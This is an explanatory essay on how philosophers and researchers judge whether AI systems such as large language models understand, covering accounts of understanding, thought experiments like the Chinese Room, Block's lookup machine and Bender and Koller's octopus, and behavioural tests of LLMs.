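# How people decide whether AI systems understand, and how human self-regard affects the judgement

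## What it means to say that a machine understands

Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems understand what they deal with, such as a language, a disease or the motion of a falling stone, or only produce the outputs that a person with understanding would produce. The question is older than the computer. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) begins its survey with René Descartes, who allowed that someone might build a machine that utters words but thought it inconceivable that such a machine could reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it. Large language models (LLMs) have since made the question a practical one. An LLM is a neural network, a computing system made of many simple connected units. Engineers train it to predict text, then usually train it further to answer questions and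 carry out tasks. LLMs converse fluently about almost anything, yet well-informed people who examine the same LLM reach opposite conclusions about whether it understands.

Some of that disagreement is about what is being asked. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues put every question about whether a machine understands into the form "Does system S understand target T?" In this form, understanding is a relation between a system and a particular target, and a question that leaves either one vague has no definite answer.

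### The system and the target

The question "Do LLMs understand language?" is about every network of a certain design, including those that nobody has built yet. An unqualified "no" is a strong claim, because one model that understood English would refute it, and no number of failures would settle whether the next model understands. "Does GPT-3.5 understand English?" is about one trained model in a fixed state, so a test can provide direct evidence.

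S, the system being judged, also changes if the model can use some resource while it works. LLMs of a few years ago did worse on letter-analogy puzzles when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, report one explanation, which is that the shuffled puzzles require counting, and those models counted unreliably unless they could run a computer program. If that is right, the answer to "does it grasp the analogy?" may depend on whether S includes a programming tool.

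A model and its user together form a further system, which can do worse than the better of the two would alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) notes that LLMs score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams, then describes an experiment in which members of the public worked through medical cases with a chatbot's help. The participants identified relevant conditions in roughly a third of the cases and chose the right action in under 44%, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. A control group with ordinary resources such as an internet search did as well. The researchers read the conversations from 30 cases and found that people often gave the model incomplete or wrong information and that the model sometimes misled them, Nature Asia (2026) reports. The models dated from 2024 and the figures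 have probably aged, but a model's exam score still doesn't measure how well people do with its help.

T, the thing to be understood, matters just as much. An LLM given the words "The keys to the cabinet" will rate "are" as a likelier continuation than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner cite a large body of such tests as evidence that LLMs are sensitive to the structure of sentences. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) describes the argument that an LLM can use the word "tickle" but has never felt the sensation, and that understanding a tickle means connecting the word with the sensation. A person can consistently say that the same model understands sentence structure but not the meaning of "tickle".

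### Two accounts and two further requirements

Philosophers often start from the idea that understanding a subject means grasping how its parts depend on or relate to one another, and not only knowing separate facts about it. Others, following James Woodward, look to the ability to answer "what if things had been different?" questions by working out what else would change, and what would stay the same, if one part of the subject changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes a car mechanic who can make sense of an engine she has never seen before and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others.

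The accounts differ beyond this starting point, and Chen and colleagues sort them into two families. On a model-based account, understanding means having the right internal representations or algorithms. Researchers who look for a "world model" in an LLM usually have this kind of account in mind. A world model is an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world and guides behaviour. Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives one such account, in which a system understands a property of its target when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable link to the target and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that today's neural networks often meet this standard but generally fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding, partly because they unify their subject only weakly.

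In model-based accounts, it is hard to specify which internal properties count as understanding. Merely having an internal model of something does not seem to be enough. Suppose a person's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but the person regularly misapplied it. Few of us would say that he understood the law.

Ability-based accounts avoid this by defining understanding as doing the right things across a range of cases, whatever goes on inside. Their best-known precursor is Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use, so someone who can use "bottle" properly in different contexts understands the word. This view suits AI research, which usually measures systems with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). But nobody ever observes a whole ability. A finite run of successes is compatible with both a narrow ability and a broad one, so deciding which to attribute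 requires something besides those successes.

Either account can also include what Chen and colleagues call an etiological requirement, that the representation or ability must have the right causal history, such as contact with the things it concerns. They imagine an image classifier that sorts a photograph into "class 949". On this view, 949 is the class of strawberries because people gathered pictures of strawberries and labelled them for training. An LLM's contact with strawberries comes through the people who wrote about them. Some philosophers think this indirect link is enough for the model's words to refer to strawberries, while critics require sensory and bodily contact, or an intention to communicate.

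A thought experiment about an AI therapist isolates the role of history more clearly. The system has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions. It has never interacted with Alex B., who is so similar that sessions with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Anyone who feels that the system understands Alex but not Alex B. must be relying on history, because nothing in its internal state or behaviour distinguishes the two. Philosophers also disagree about whether human understanding depends on how it was acquired. The Stanford Encyclopedia recounts Jonathan Kvanvig's example of a reader whose dyslexia miraculously turns every one of the many errors in a history book into a truth. Kvanvig thinks this reader could come to understand the subject. Duncan Pritchard and others reply that a person has to come by their grasp of a subject in the right kind of way.

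The remaining addition is a phenomenological requirement, that the system have relevant conscious experience. The philosopher Stephen Turner observes that a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is isn't commenting on the girl's vocabulary. The requirement is somewhat plausible for understanding love or grief, but much less so for understanding falling objects. The feeling of understanding is also a poor guide even in people, who often believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift and turn out to be badly wrong. There is no widely accepted way to measure experience, so there is currently no agreed test of whether a machine meets the requirement.

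Chen and colleagues endorse none of these options. They think that several senses of "understanding" can be legitimate and that people should say which one they mean.

### A table of measurements and a formula

Two imaginary programs illustrate these accounts of understanding. Each takes a number of seconds and returns the distance that an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP holds a table of measured distances for one second, two seconds and so on, and returns the matching entry. EQUATION instead computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where d is the distance in metres, t is the time in seconds and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula ignores air friction, which affects the measured distances.

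Given 2.5 seconds, a time missing from the table, EQUATION squares it to get 6.25, multiplies by 9.8 and halves the result, which gives about 30.6 metres. LOOK-UP has no entry to return. A programmer could patch it to average the entries on either side. Ignoring air friction, those are 19.6 metres for two seconds and 44.1 metres for three, so it would return about 31.9 metres, more than a metre too far. With an entry for every tenth of a second, the averaging error would shrink to about a centimetre. But even the patched program could not give a distance for a time beyond the last row.

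On a model-based account, EQUATION understands falling objects more deeply than LOOK-UP, despite its lower score, because it explicitly represents how distance depends on time. LOOK-UP contains only instances of that dependence.

An ability-based account can't settle whether a machine understands until someone specifies which abilities count. If only the test score counts, LOOK-UP does better, by 83 to 76. If success on new cases counts, which is how AI researchers tend to use the word "understand", EQUATION does better because it can handle 2.5 seconds. The patched table suggests that this advantage is a matter of degree, since it shrinks as the table gets finer, at least within the range the table covers.

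With an etiological requirement added, LOOK-UP does better than one might expect. If its entries are real measurements, it is directly connected to particular objects that fell through real air. Perhaps it understands something about those objects, though crediting it with an understanding of gravity would be too generous. The example doesn't specify EQUATION's history, but its formula is good evidence that measurements shaped it at some point. If they did, EQUATION may have a claim to understanding the wider target. A phenomenological requirement does not separate the programs. Presumably neither has any experience, in which case neither understands anything. Chen and colleagues suspect that experience matters more to people's reactions to the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers Chinese messages by following a rule book.

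Woodward's kind of question adds a complication. One such question is how far the object would fall in 2.5 seconds on the Moon, where g is about 1.6 m/s². The formula gives 5 metres, but EQUATION accepts only a time as input, so someone would have to change g in the program. It is then unclear whether the program can answer the question, or the program together with the person who edits it. We have to specify S before we can use either account to decide.

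### Evidence that constitutes and evidence that indicates

Two scientists could accept every figure above and still disagree about which program understands more. Chen and colleagues call them Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode. Dr Benchmark thinks that scoring well on the test is all or part of what understanding is. Dr Decode thinks the score only indicates understanding, as a fever indicates an infection, and that understanding consists of the structure inside the program. More testing will not settle the disagreement, because they already agree about the results.

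Even for people who define understanding as an ability, a single test score is in practice nearly always just an indicator, because the ability they care about is wider than the test. Indicators can mislead. Mitchell and Krakauer describe the case of BERT, an early language model that came close to human performance on a test of arguments. In one item, the argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not be barred from full citizenship for life. BERT had to choose which statement fitted the argument, that grand theft auto is a felony or that it isn't. A research group then found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When the group altered the test to remove these clues, BERT's performance dropped to roughly the level of guessing. The natural conclusion is that BERT never had the ability that the first score seemed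 to indicate.

A test score that is good evidence of understanding in people may not be good evidence of it in machines. When a law graduate does well in the bar exam, we infer legal understanding partly from what we know about graduates, who have had relevant experience and can usually apply what they learned to new problems. According to Chen and colleagues, GPT-4, an LLM from 2023, scored within the top 10%, but it had no legal experience and may not be able to generalise in the same way. The inference may still hold for GPT-4, but it needs a separate justification.

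Whether a model understands matters to the people who use it. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, imagine a doctor with a puzzling case and an LLM that proposes an intriguing diagnosis. If the model scores 95% on a diagnostic benchmark, she has some reason to trust it, but a model can score well by relying on shortcuts, and she has to decide about this patient. She could check the model's record on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what disease the patient has, which is what she wants to find out. So she has to ask about the process behind the answer. Does it track the causes of the disease, or only the wording of the notes? Would the diagnosis change if irrelevant details changed? Does it fit with what the model says about complications and treatment? Philosophers built their accounts of understanding from more or less these questions.

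Queloz and Beckmann use the doctor's case to argue against dropping the word "understanding" and speaking only of statistics or pattern-matching. A mathematical description of an LLM applies equally to its accurate diagnoses and its ludicrous ones, and they argue that any vocabulary that can distinguish the two brings back the concept of understanding under another name. A sceptic can reply that the doctor only needs to distinguish sound from unsound processing, and that this distinction leaves out much of what people mean when they say that a colleague understands. Queloz and Beckmann would partly agree, since they think the inherited concept carries assumptions about human minds that don't hold for LLMs and needs to be rebuilt before it can guide trust.

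### Competence and performance

The BERT case illustrates a distinction that cognitive scientists take from the linguist Noam Chomsky, between competence, which is what a system can do under suitable conditions, and performance, which is what it does on a given test. Millière and Rathkopf give the examples of a student who passes by cheating without knowing the subject, and a student who knows it but fails out of anxiety. A machine can also pass without competence, even though it isn't being dishonest. An LLM that relied on a giant table of memorised sums would pass many arithmetic tests but lack competence at addition, because it couldn't use the table for sums that weren't in it.

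Like an anxious student, a competent system can fail a test because of an auxiliary factor, which is something outside the ability being tested. A student may be unable to solve a problem in her head, for example, but solve it at once with pen and paper. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an LLM that has had only the first stage of training, in predicting text. The model may be unable to answer in the format a test requires, yet the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may show the relevant competence. Comparisons with people can be unfair for a similar reason if the human participants get instructions and practice trials and the model gets neither.

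The distinction is easy to abuse. Admirers of LLMs can blame every failure on some auxiliary factor, and sceptics can attribute every success to a shortcut. Either explanation is credible only if someone tests it, for instance by letting the model write out its steps and seeing whether its score rises, or by removing the suspected clue and seeing whether the score falls. It is also unclear how much help should count as suitable conditions, because with enough help from the tester, the competence shown may belong to the model and the tester together.

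### Two opposite errors, and human self-regard

Anthropomorphism is crediting a non-human with human traits without enough evidence. The standard example is ELIZA, a simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, which some of its users came to believe understood them. Anthropocentrism is judging non-humans by human standards without a reason for applying those standards. An example is denying that an LLM is competent at addition only because its method, though general and reliable, isn't the human one. The primatologist Frans de Waal calls much the same error in the study of animals "anthropodenial", and the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" for measuring non-humans against an exaggerated picture of human thought. Human standards are sometimes the right ones, however. If the question is whether a machine understands a grieving patient, how people experience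 grief is plainly relevant.

Researchers don't guard against the two errors equally. Millière and Rathkopf observe that people who study LLMs almost always use the distinction between competence and performance to doubt successes, and seldom to doubt failures. They suspect that the motive is a respectable wish to restrain excessive claims, but think that one bias does not correct another. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, object to the related habit of inferring from failure on an altered task that the LLM lacks the capacity altogether. They argue that this treats a capacity as all or nothing, when it comes in degrees even among people. Doubting successes more than failures does not by itself prove bias, however, because LLMs learn from enormous quantities of text that may include the test questions. That is a reason to be more suspicious of their successes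 than of a schoolchild's.

Human self-regard is the wish to see humans, or one's own group, as special or superior, especially in their ability to reason. It is a motive, whereas anthropocentrism is an error in reasoning that may come from habit or from having few examples other than humans.

Motives can influence people's judgement of whether a machine understands because there is no agreed measure of understanding. Keller and Eisenmann note that the word has no universally agreed definition, and Millière and Buckner point out that background assumptions, which people often leave unstated, determine what evidence counts as relevant. A judge can therefore move from Dr Benchmark's position to Dr Decode's without denying any results. Someone who dislikes the thought of a machine that understands might first ask for good scores and, once the machine achieves them, for the right internal structure,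 then the right history, and finally consciousness. Each of these criteria has serious defenders, who may hold their view for reasons unconnected with machines. Other motives, such as a company's interest in having customers believe that its product understands them, can push the other way. A verdict that someone reaches out of vanity can still be correct, so evidence of the motive would be a reason to re-examine the criterion but would not settle whether the machine understands.

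## Thought experiments about machines that only seem to understand

People who think that good answers are not enough for understanding usually defend the view by imagining something that converses well but, they say, plainly understands nothing. The best-known cases all bear on a position the mathematician Alan Turing took in 1950, before any machine could hold a conversation.

### The oral examination and the polite convention

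Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, dismissed the question "Can machines think?" as too meaningless to discuss and asked instead whether a computer could pass for a person in typed conversation. He then answered a series of objections. He thought the "heads in the sand" objection, that thinking machines would be too dreadful, needed consolation more than refutation. He gave more attention to an argument from consciousness, which he found in a 1949 lecture by the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson.

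Jefferson held that a machine equals a brain only if it writes a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it has felt, and knows that it wrote it. He also held that no mechanism can feel anything, though it may "artificially signal" a feeling. Together, these claims imply that no machine equals a brain, however good its sonnets are.

Turing objected to Jefferson's requirement but did not dispute his claim about mechanisms. In its extreme form, the requirement implies that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine, and the same reasoning applies to other people. Person A would then believe that A thinks and B does not, while person B believed the opposite. Turing wrote that people avoid this quarrel through "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected most supporters of Jefferson's argument to abandon it rather than doubt that other people think, and then to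 accept his test for machines.

To show that behaviour can be a demanding standard, Turing pointed to the viva voce, an oral examination used to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". His imaginary examiner asks the writer of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The writer says it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the writer says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison. The writer replies that a winter's day means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. Each question depends on the previous answer, so a student can't prepare by memorising replies.

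The comparison with other people is weaker than Turing made it look, because we know more about people than how they behave. They have brains like ours and learned to talk much as we did. The philosopher John Searle (1980) makes this point about apes and dogs in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. We credit them with mental states partly because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do, and partly because they are visibly made of similar stuff. With a computer, we have only the first reason. Turing's argument still works against anyone who demands direct proof of feeling from a machine, since nobody has had such proof from another person.

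How much an oral examination shows also depends on the examiner. Rapaport (2026) observes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that LLMs are typically tested this way, with no human respondent for comparison. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, did well in friendly conversation by ranking key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the word "father" outranked "everybody" and triggered one of a few stock remarks about fathers. Anyone who probed it could quickly expose it. This leaves open what to conclude about a machine that withstood every question an examiner could think of.

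### The Chinese Room

Searle argued that a machine that seems to understand might still understand nothing. His target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, people say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could do the same using a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that a program like this literally understood the stories.

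Searle imagines doing the program's work himself. He knows no Chinese and is locked in a room, where he receives Chinese writing and rules in English for matching symbols to one another by shape. Unknown to him, the writing consists of a story and questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are the answers. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories in the ordinary way.

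In the room, Searle does everything a computer does when it runs the program, and he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese, and a computer that has nothing more than the program doesn't understand it either. This reasoning doesn't depend on the details of the rules, so Searle applies the conclusion to every possible program. His explanation is that programs work only on the form of symbols, their syntax, whereas understanding requires intentionality, the property of being about something. He accepts that some machines can understand, since he considers brains to be machines, and he thinks Martians with a different chemistry might understand too.

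Researchers at Berkeley gave what Searle calls the systems reply. They argued that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside the man, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either.

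This last step is doubtful, because something in a person can have a property that the person lacks. A man's immune system can recognise a virus that he has never heard of. Searle considered the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But this describes what the man knows about the symbols, and the dispute is over whether the Chinese subsystem knows more. Searle in turn accused his critics of assuming their conclusion, saying that their only reason to credit the subsystem with understanding was that it produced the right answers. Both complaints seem fair, so neither the example nor the systems reply settles whether the system understands.

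The robot reply, from Yale, was to put the computer inside a robot with a television camera and limbs, so that its symbols would have causal connections to things such as hamburgers. Searle first notes that this concedes that understanding depends on more than a program. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some he sends out move the legs, but he knows neither fact and still understands nothing. Someone who thinks that causal connections ground meaning can answer that Searle's ignorance is irrelevant, since a person can see even though no single cell in their visual system knows that its signals come from the eyes.

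Some writers think LLMs have refuted Searle's argument. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* describes how an LLM represents each word as a long list of numbers, which places "shoe" nearer to "boot" than to "tree". It argues that this is a kind of semantics that Searle's rule book lacked, and that models with image recognition can also connect the word "apple" to an apple in front of the camera. These word representations are a good reason to stop picturing an LLM as a list of rules for exchanging one symbol for another. But Searle's argument was about any program, and the man in the room could multiply the lists of numbers without knowing what they stood for. An LLM's map of word meanings therefore doesn't change the dispute over the systems reply.

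### A table of every conversation

Ned Block's machine is simpler than Searle's room, and it has persuaded more people, probably because Block could explain what is wrong with it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued against the idea that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all. He imagined programmers listing every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's contributions are sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and so on.

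Block's machine has the capacity to reply sensibly, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because it only matches inputs and retrieves stored replies. Intelligence therefore depends on how a system produces its replies, as well as on its capacity to reply sensibly. The same reasoning is a problem for any account of understanding that is based on abilities and disregards what goes on inside the system.

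Block is careful not to require that intelligent beings process information as humans do. If we met Martians who traded with us and enjoyed our films, and then found that their minds worked on quite different principles, he thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent. He also thinks the machine's history doesn't matter, and that it would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced the tapes without any programmers. He says the machine lacks a certain richness of processing, though he admits that he can't say exactly what the richness consists in.

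Such a table would be too large to exist. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000 possibilities for the first word of a conversation and 10,000 for the second, which makes 10⁸ pairs. For a conversation of 200 words, the number is 10,000²⁰⁰, or 10⁸⁰⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if every atom stored one conversation, the table would fill 10⁷²⁰ universes.

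Most of those strings are gibberish, and a programmer could save space in other ways. Block describes a version that stores a branching tree with one reply for each thing the judge might say, so only the judge's words multiply the number of branches. If the judge contributes 100 of the 200 words, the tree has up to 10⁴⁰⁰ branches. Restricting the judge to Basic English, a simplified vocabulary of 850 words, reduces this to about 10²⁹³. Block's own estimate for an hour's conversation, which he calls arbitrary, was 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

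Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute that kind of claim. I think he is right, but the numbers matter a great deal when judging a real machine. An LLM with a trillion 16-bit weights stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If it replies sensibly across a large part of the conversations people might have with it, it can't be looking the replies up. It must work them out from something far shorter than a list of them, which is possible only by exploiting regularities in language or in the things people talk about, much as EQUATION did with falling objects. Millière and Buckner add direct evidence that LLMs are not literally Block's machine. LLMs memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity to do so is limited, and they produce text that is not in their training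 data.

This does not show that compression is enough for understanding. A program that shrinks text files also exploits regularities, and nobody thinks it understands the text. A machine can also exploit the wrong regularities, as BERT did when it used clue words to score well on arguments about felons. Block suspected that a machine combining a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's could match most people in a short test, because people often misread questions or ramble.

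Block also considered adding a condition to the definition, so that intelligence would be the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially as the conversation gets longer. He pointed out that anyone who adds this condition has already agreed that inner processing matters. He also doubted that it would be enough. His example was a computer that calculates the paths of all the particles in your body and moves a robot accordingly. It solves the same equations over and over, so its task doesn't grow exponentially, and the robot behaves just as you would. Block thought that it would mimic your doing philosophy without doing any, but he conceded that he had only sketched the case for this. People who think that a faithful enough simulation of a thinker does think will disagree with him.

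### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) make a different kind of argument, because their imagined creature eventually reveals that it does not understand. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

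While A is chatting about her day, the octopus replies convincingly. Then she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks B how it went. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or rope are, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say about similar-sounding messages. A accepts this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases her and she asks what she can make out of some sticks to defend herself, but the octopus can't help.

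Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things outside language that a speaker wants to get across. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. A system that learns only by predicting text receives only the expressions. Bender and Koller argue that expressions alone don't carry enough information to reconstruct the relation, just as nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary. They conclude that such a system can't learn meaning from any amount of text, and that a sensitive enough test will show that it hasn't.

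That last claim is a prediction, so the octopus is easier to test than the Chinese Room. When Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's LLMs give sensible advice about bears. They were trained on a great deal of text by people who have met bears, whereas the octopus learned from only two correspondents. Bender and Koller say that the amount of text is irrelevant to their point. If so, the advice must come from something other than meaning, and the prediction that the system will eventually fail is much weaker.

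Bender and Koller faced a similar problem with translation. Researchers had begun to train translation systems on separate collections of text in two languages, with nothing to link them. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, it would seem to contradict their conclusion. They added that the result might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This position is consistent, but anyone who takes it can no longer use poor translation as evidence that a system doesn't understand.

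The argument also covers less than people often assume. Bender and Koller restrict it to systems trained only on form, and allow that pictures, records of interaction or even reading-comprehension exercises could supply some meaning. Current chatbots are also trained on examples of good answers and on human rankings of their replies, and many can process images. Bender and Koller also point out that children learn language by attending to things together with other people. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. This is good evidence about how children learn, but another kind of learner might learn differently.

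### How words reach their objects

The octopus has never seen or handled a coconut, and it has never taken part in an exchange in which someone meant one. Bender and Koller stress the missing intent, while other critics of LLMs stress the missing sensory contact.

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) reply that people's own words don't depend on contact of this kind. Suppose that Luke, who is taking a logic class, reads a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts the sentence to a friend. He has said something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano, although everything substantial he believes about the man fits Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would refer to nobody. On this view, called externalism, the difference is that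 Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back, person by person, to Peano.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam noted that many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet if one of them points to an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false. The word refers to beeches because the speaker's community, including its experts, uses it for beeches.

LLMs learn from text that linguistic communities wrote. If words refer because of their history, regardless of what their user believes or has experienced, then an LLM's words also refer if they share that history. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that LLMs' words refer. They think the remaining question is whether an LLM belongs to the relevant linguistic community, and they find the obvious reasons for denying it unconvincing.

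The most serious of those reasons concerns intention. In Saul Kripke's original version of externalism, someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they learned it from, and it is unclear whether an LLM can intend anything. Millière and Buckner report several answers to this problem. Koch argues that an LLM's design, which makes it reproduce existing patterns of use, plays the role that intention plays in people. Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on a name's reference.

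Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, accept that model output has meaning but hold that the meaning is derivative. It comes through a causal chain from the people who wrote the original text, which makes the model more like a library than a librarian. Even a crude program that picks each word based on the few words before it can produce sentences with this kind of meaning. LLMs strain the comparison because they seem able to introduce new names, for instance for the parts of a picture they have just drawn in typed characters. No causal chain links such a name to a human author. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that if attributing beliefs and intentions to LLMs best explains what they do, then LLMs have beliefs and intentions, including the intentions that naming requires.

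If the externalists are right, sceptics can no longer argue that an LLM's words are meaningless because it has only ever encountered text. But this would not mean that LLMs understand much. Luke refers to Peano while understanding almost nothing about him, and a word-picking program can inherit reference without understanding anything. Mandelkern and Linzen themselves separate the question of whether an LLM's words refer from the question of whether the LLM does. On their account, reference is so easy to acquire that having it shows little about how well the speaker understands the subject.

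Piantadosi and Hill (whose view Millière and Buckner also describe) explain meaning without appealing to reference. They point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machines exist. In their view, its meaning comes from its connections with other concepts, and text contains plenty of evidence about those connections. This account is closer to what people usually mean by understanding, but critics doubt that statistical associations between words amount to the inferences it needs.

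### Taking part in a practice

Several recent philosophers use Wittgenstein's idea that meaning is use to argue against machine understanding, although the idea seems to favour a machine that uses words well. For Wittgenstein, using a word correctly means taking part in a "language game", a shared activity with standards that the participants hold one another to. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that when a person talks to an LLM, only the person upholds the standards. The person decides whether a reply is correct, people are responsible for the consequences, and the reply counts as a reason or evidence only if someone treats it as such. To assert something in the full sense is to make a commitment that others can challenge, and to face consequences if it turns out to be unfounded. An LLM makes no such commitment, however well it talks, so it does not take part in the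 game.

Fenoglio acknowledges that no behaviour could overturn this conclusion, because the criterion concerns position rather than capability. That avoids the problem with the octopus thought experiment, but it also shifts the question from what a system can do to a position that people grant or withhold. If courts and professions began to hold AI systems responsible for their claims, the verdict might change without any change in the systems, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could do this. The criterion also fits some humans badly. A two-year-old who warns her brother that the stove is hot understands the claim but bears no responsibility for it. One can reply that adults are bringing her into the practice of taking responsibility, and that nobody is doing this for an LLM. That seems a fair point about responsibility, but I doubt that it settles what either of them understands.

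### What an imagined case can establish

An imagined case can refute a general claim about a concept if people judge the case correctly. Block's machine refutes the claim that sensible replies are all there is to intelligence, provided people are right that the machine is not intelligent. But there are reasons to distrust people's judgements about a machine when someone has just described how it works. Turing noticed that people tend to be disappointed by an explanation of any method a machine might use, and conclude that the method, since it must be mechanical, "is really rather base".

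These thought experiments are also hard to picture accurately. Imagine that the man in the Chinese Room follows the rules of an LLM that needs a trillion multiplications for each word. At one multiplication a second, without sleep, he would take about 32,000 years to produce a word. Searle can stipulate a faster man, but readers who imagine someone leafing through a manual are judging a different case.

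In reply to Searle's room argument, critics at Berkeley and MIT proposed a program that simulates each nerve-cell firing in a native Chinese speaker as she reads a story and answers questions about it. Searle replaced the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He concludes that the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but lacks the brain's power to produce understanding.

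The judgement survives, at least for Searle, but it would probably also survive in a case where we know it to be wrong. The philosopher William Lycan, in an objection that Block reports, asks us to imagine shrinking to the size of a molecule and standing inside a living person's sensory cortex. We would see only molecules bouncing about, and it might seem absurd that they had anything to do with the person's experience, although they do. Block accepted that the example changes people's intuitions, and warned against relying on an intuition without asking where it comes from. But he thought he could avoid the objection by having one man do all the work, because then there would be no crowd of small parts to distract us from the whole.

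Searle has a better defence. He puts himself in the room instead of relying on a look at the parts, and he would know if he understood Chinese. This settles whether the man understands. But when the pipes simulate the brain of a Chinese speaker, the simulated speaker might understand too. If asked in Chinese whether she understood the story, she would say yes. Searle thinks that nobody would be there to mean it. The man's report can't tell us whether he is right, because the man would say that he understood no Chinese whether she did or not.

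Block's judgement about the table is better supported, because he bases it on how the machine works. The table only matches inputs and retrieves stored answers. Someone who suspects that an LLM does the same on a particular task can test this by giving it problems that no stored answer would fit or by examining how it produces its replies.

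## Tests of behaviour

Block's machine can answer only questions its programmers foresaw, so a tester can expose it by asking one they did not. This is harder with an LLM. Developers rarely publish their training data, so testers often can't tell whether a question appeared in it.

One remedy is to write new questions. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) compared people with GPT-3, an LLM of the time, on a puzzle they had invented. The solver sees a grid of digits with one entry missing and has to work out the rule behind the grid. GPT-3 outscored the human participants. But a new question can still be of a familiar type, and these grids followed the rules of Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, a well-known intelligence test.

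Another remedy is to alter a question so that the same ability still solves it but a remembered answer does not. If people do about as well as before and the model does much worse, the model was probably relying on something other than the ability. Testers need the human comparison because an alteration can make a question harder for everyone. They can also delete the information the task requires. If a model still beats chance, it must be getting its answers from somewhere else.

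### Defining a concept and using it

A teacher who hears a pupil explain correctly what a haiku is will usually assume that the pupil can recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether this assumption is safe with LLMs. They argue that it works with people because human misunderstandings are few and regular. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will reveal the mistake. The researchers use the term "keystone" for a minimal set of questions that only a person with the right concept would answer correctly. An LLM might go wrong in ways that no person does, so it could pass the keystone without having the concept. They call this potemkin understanding, after the façades of Potemkin villages.

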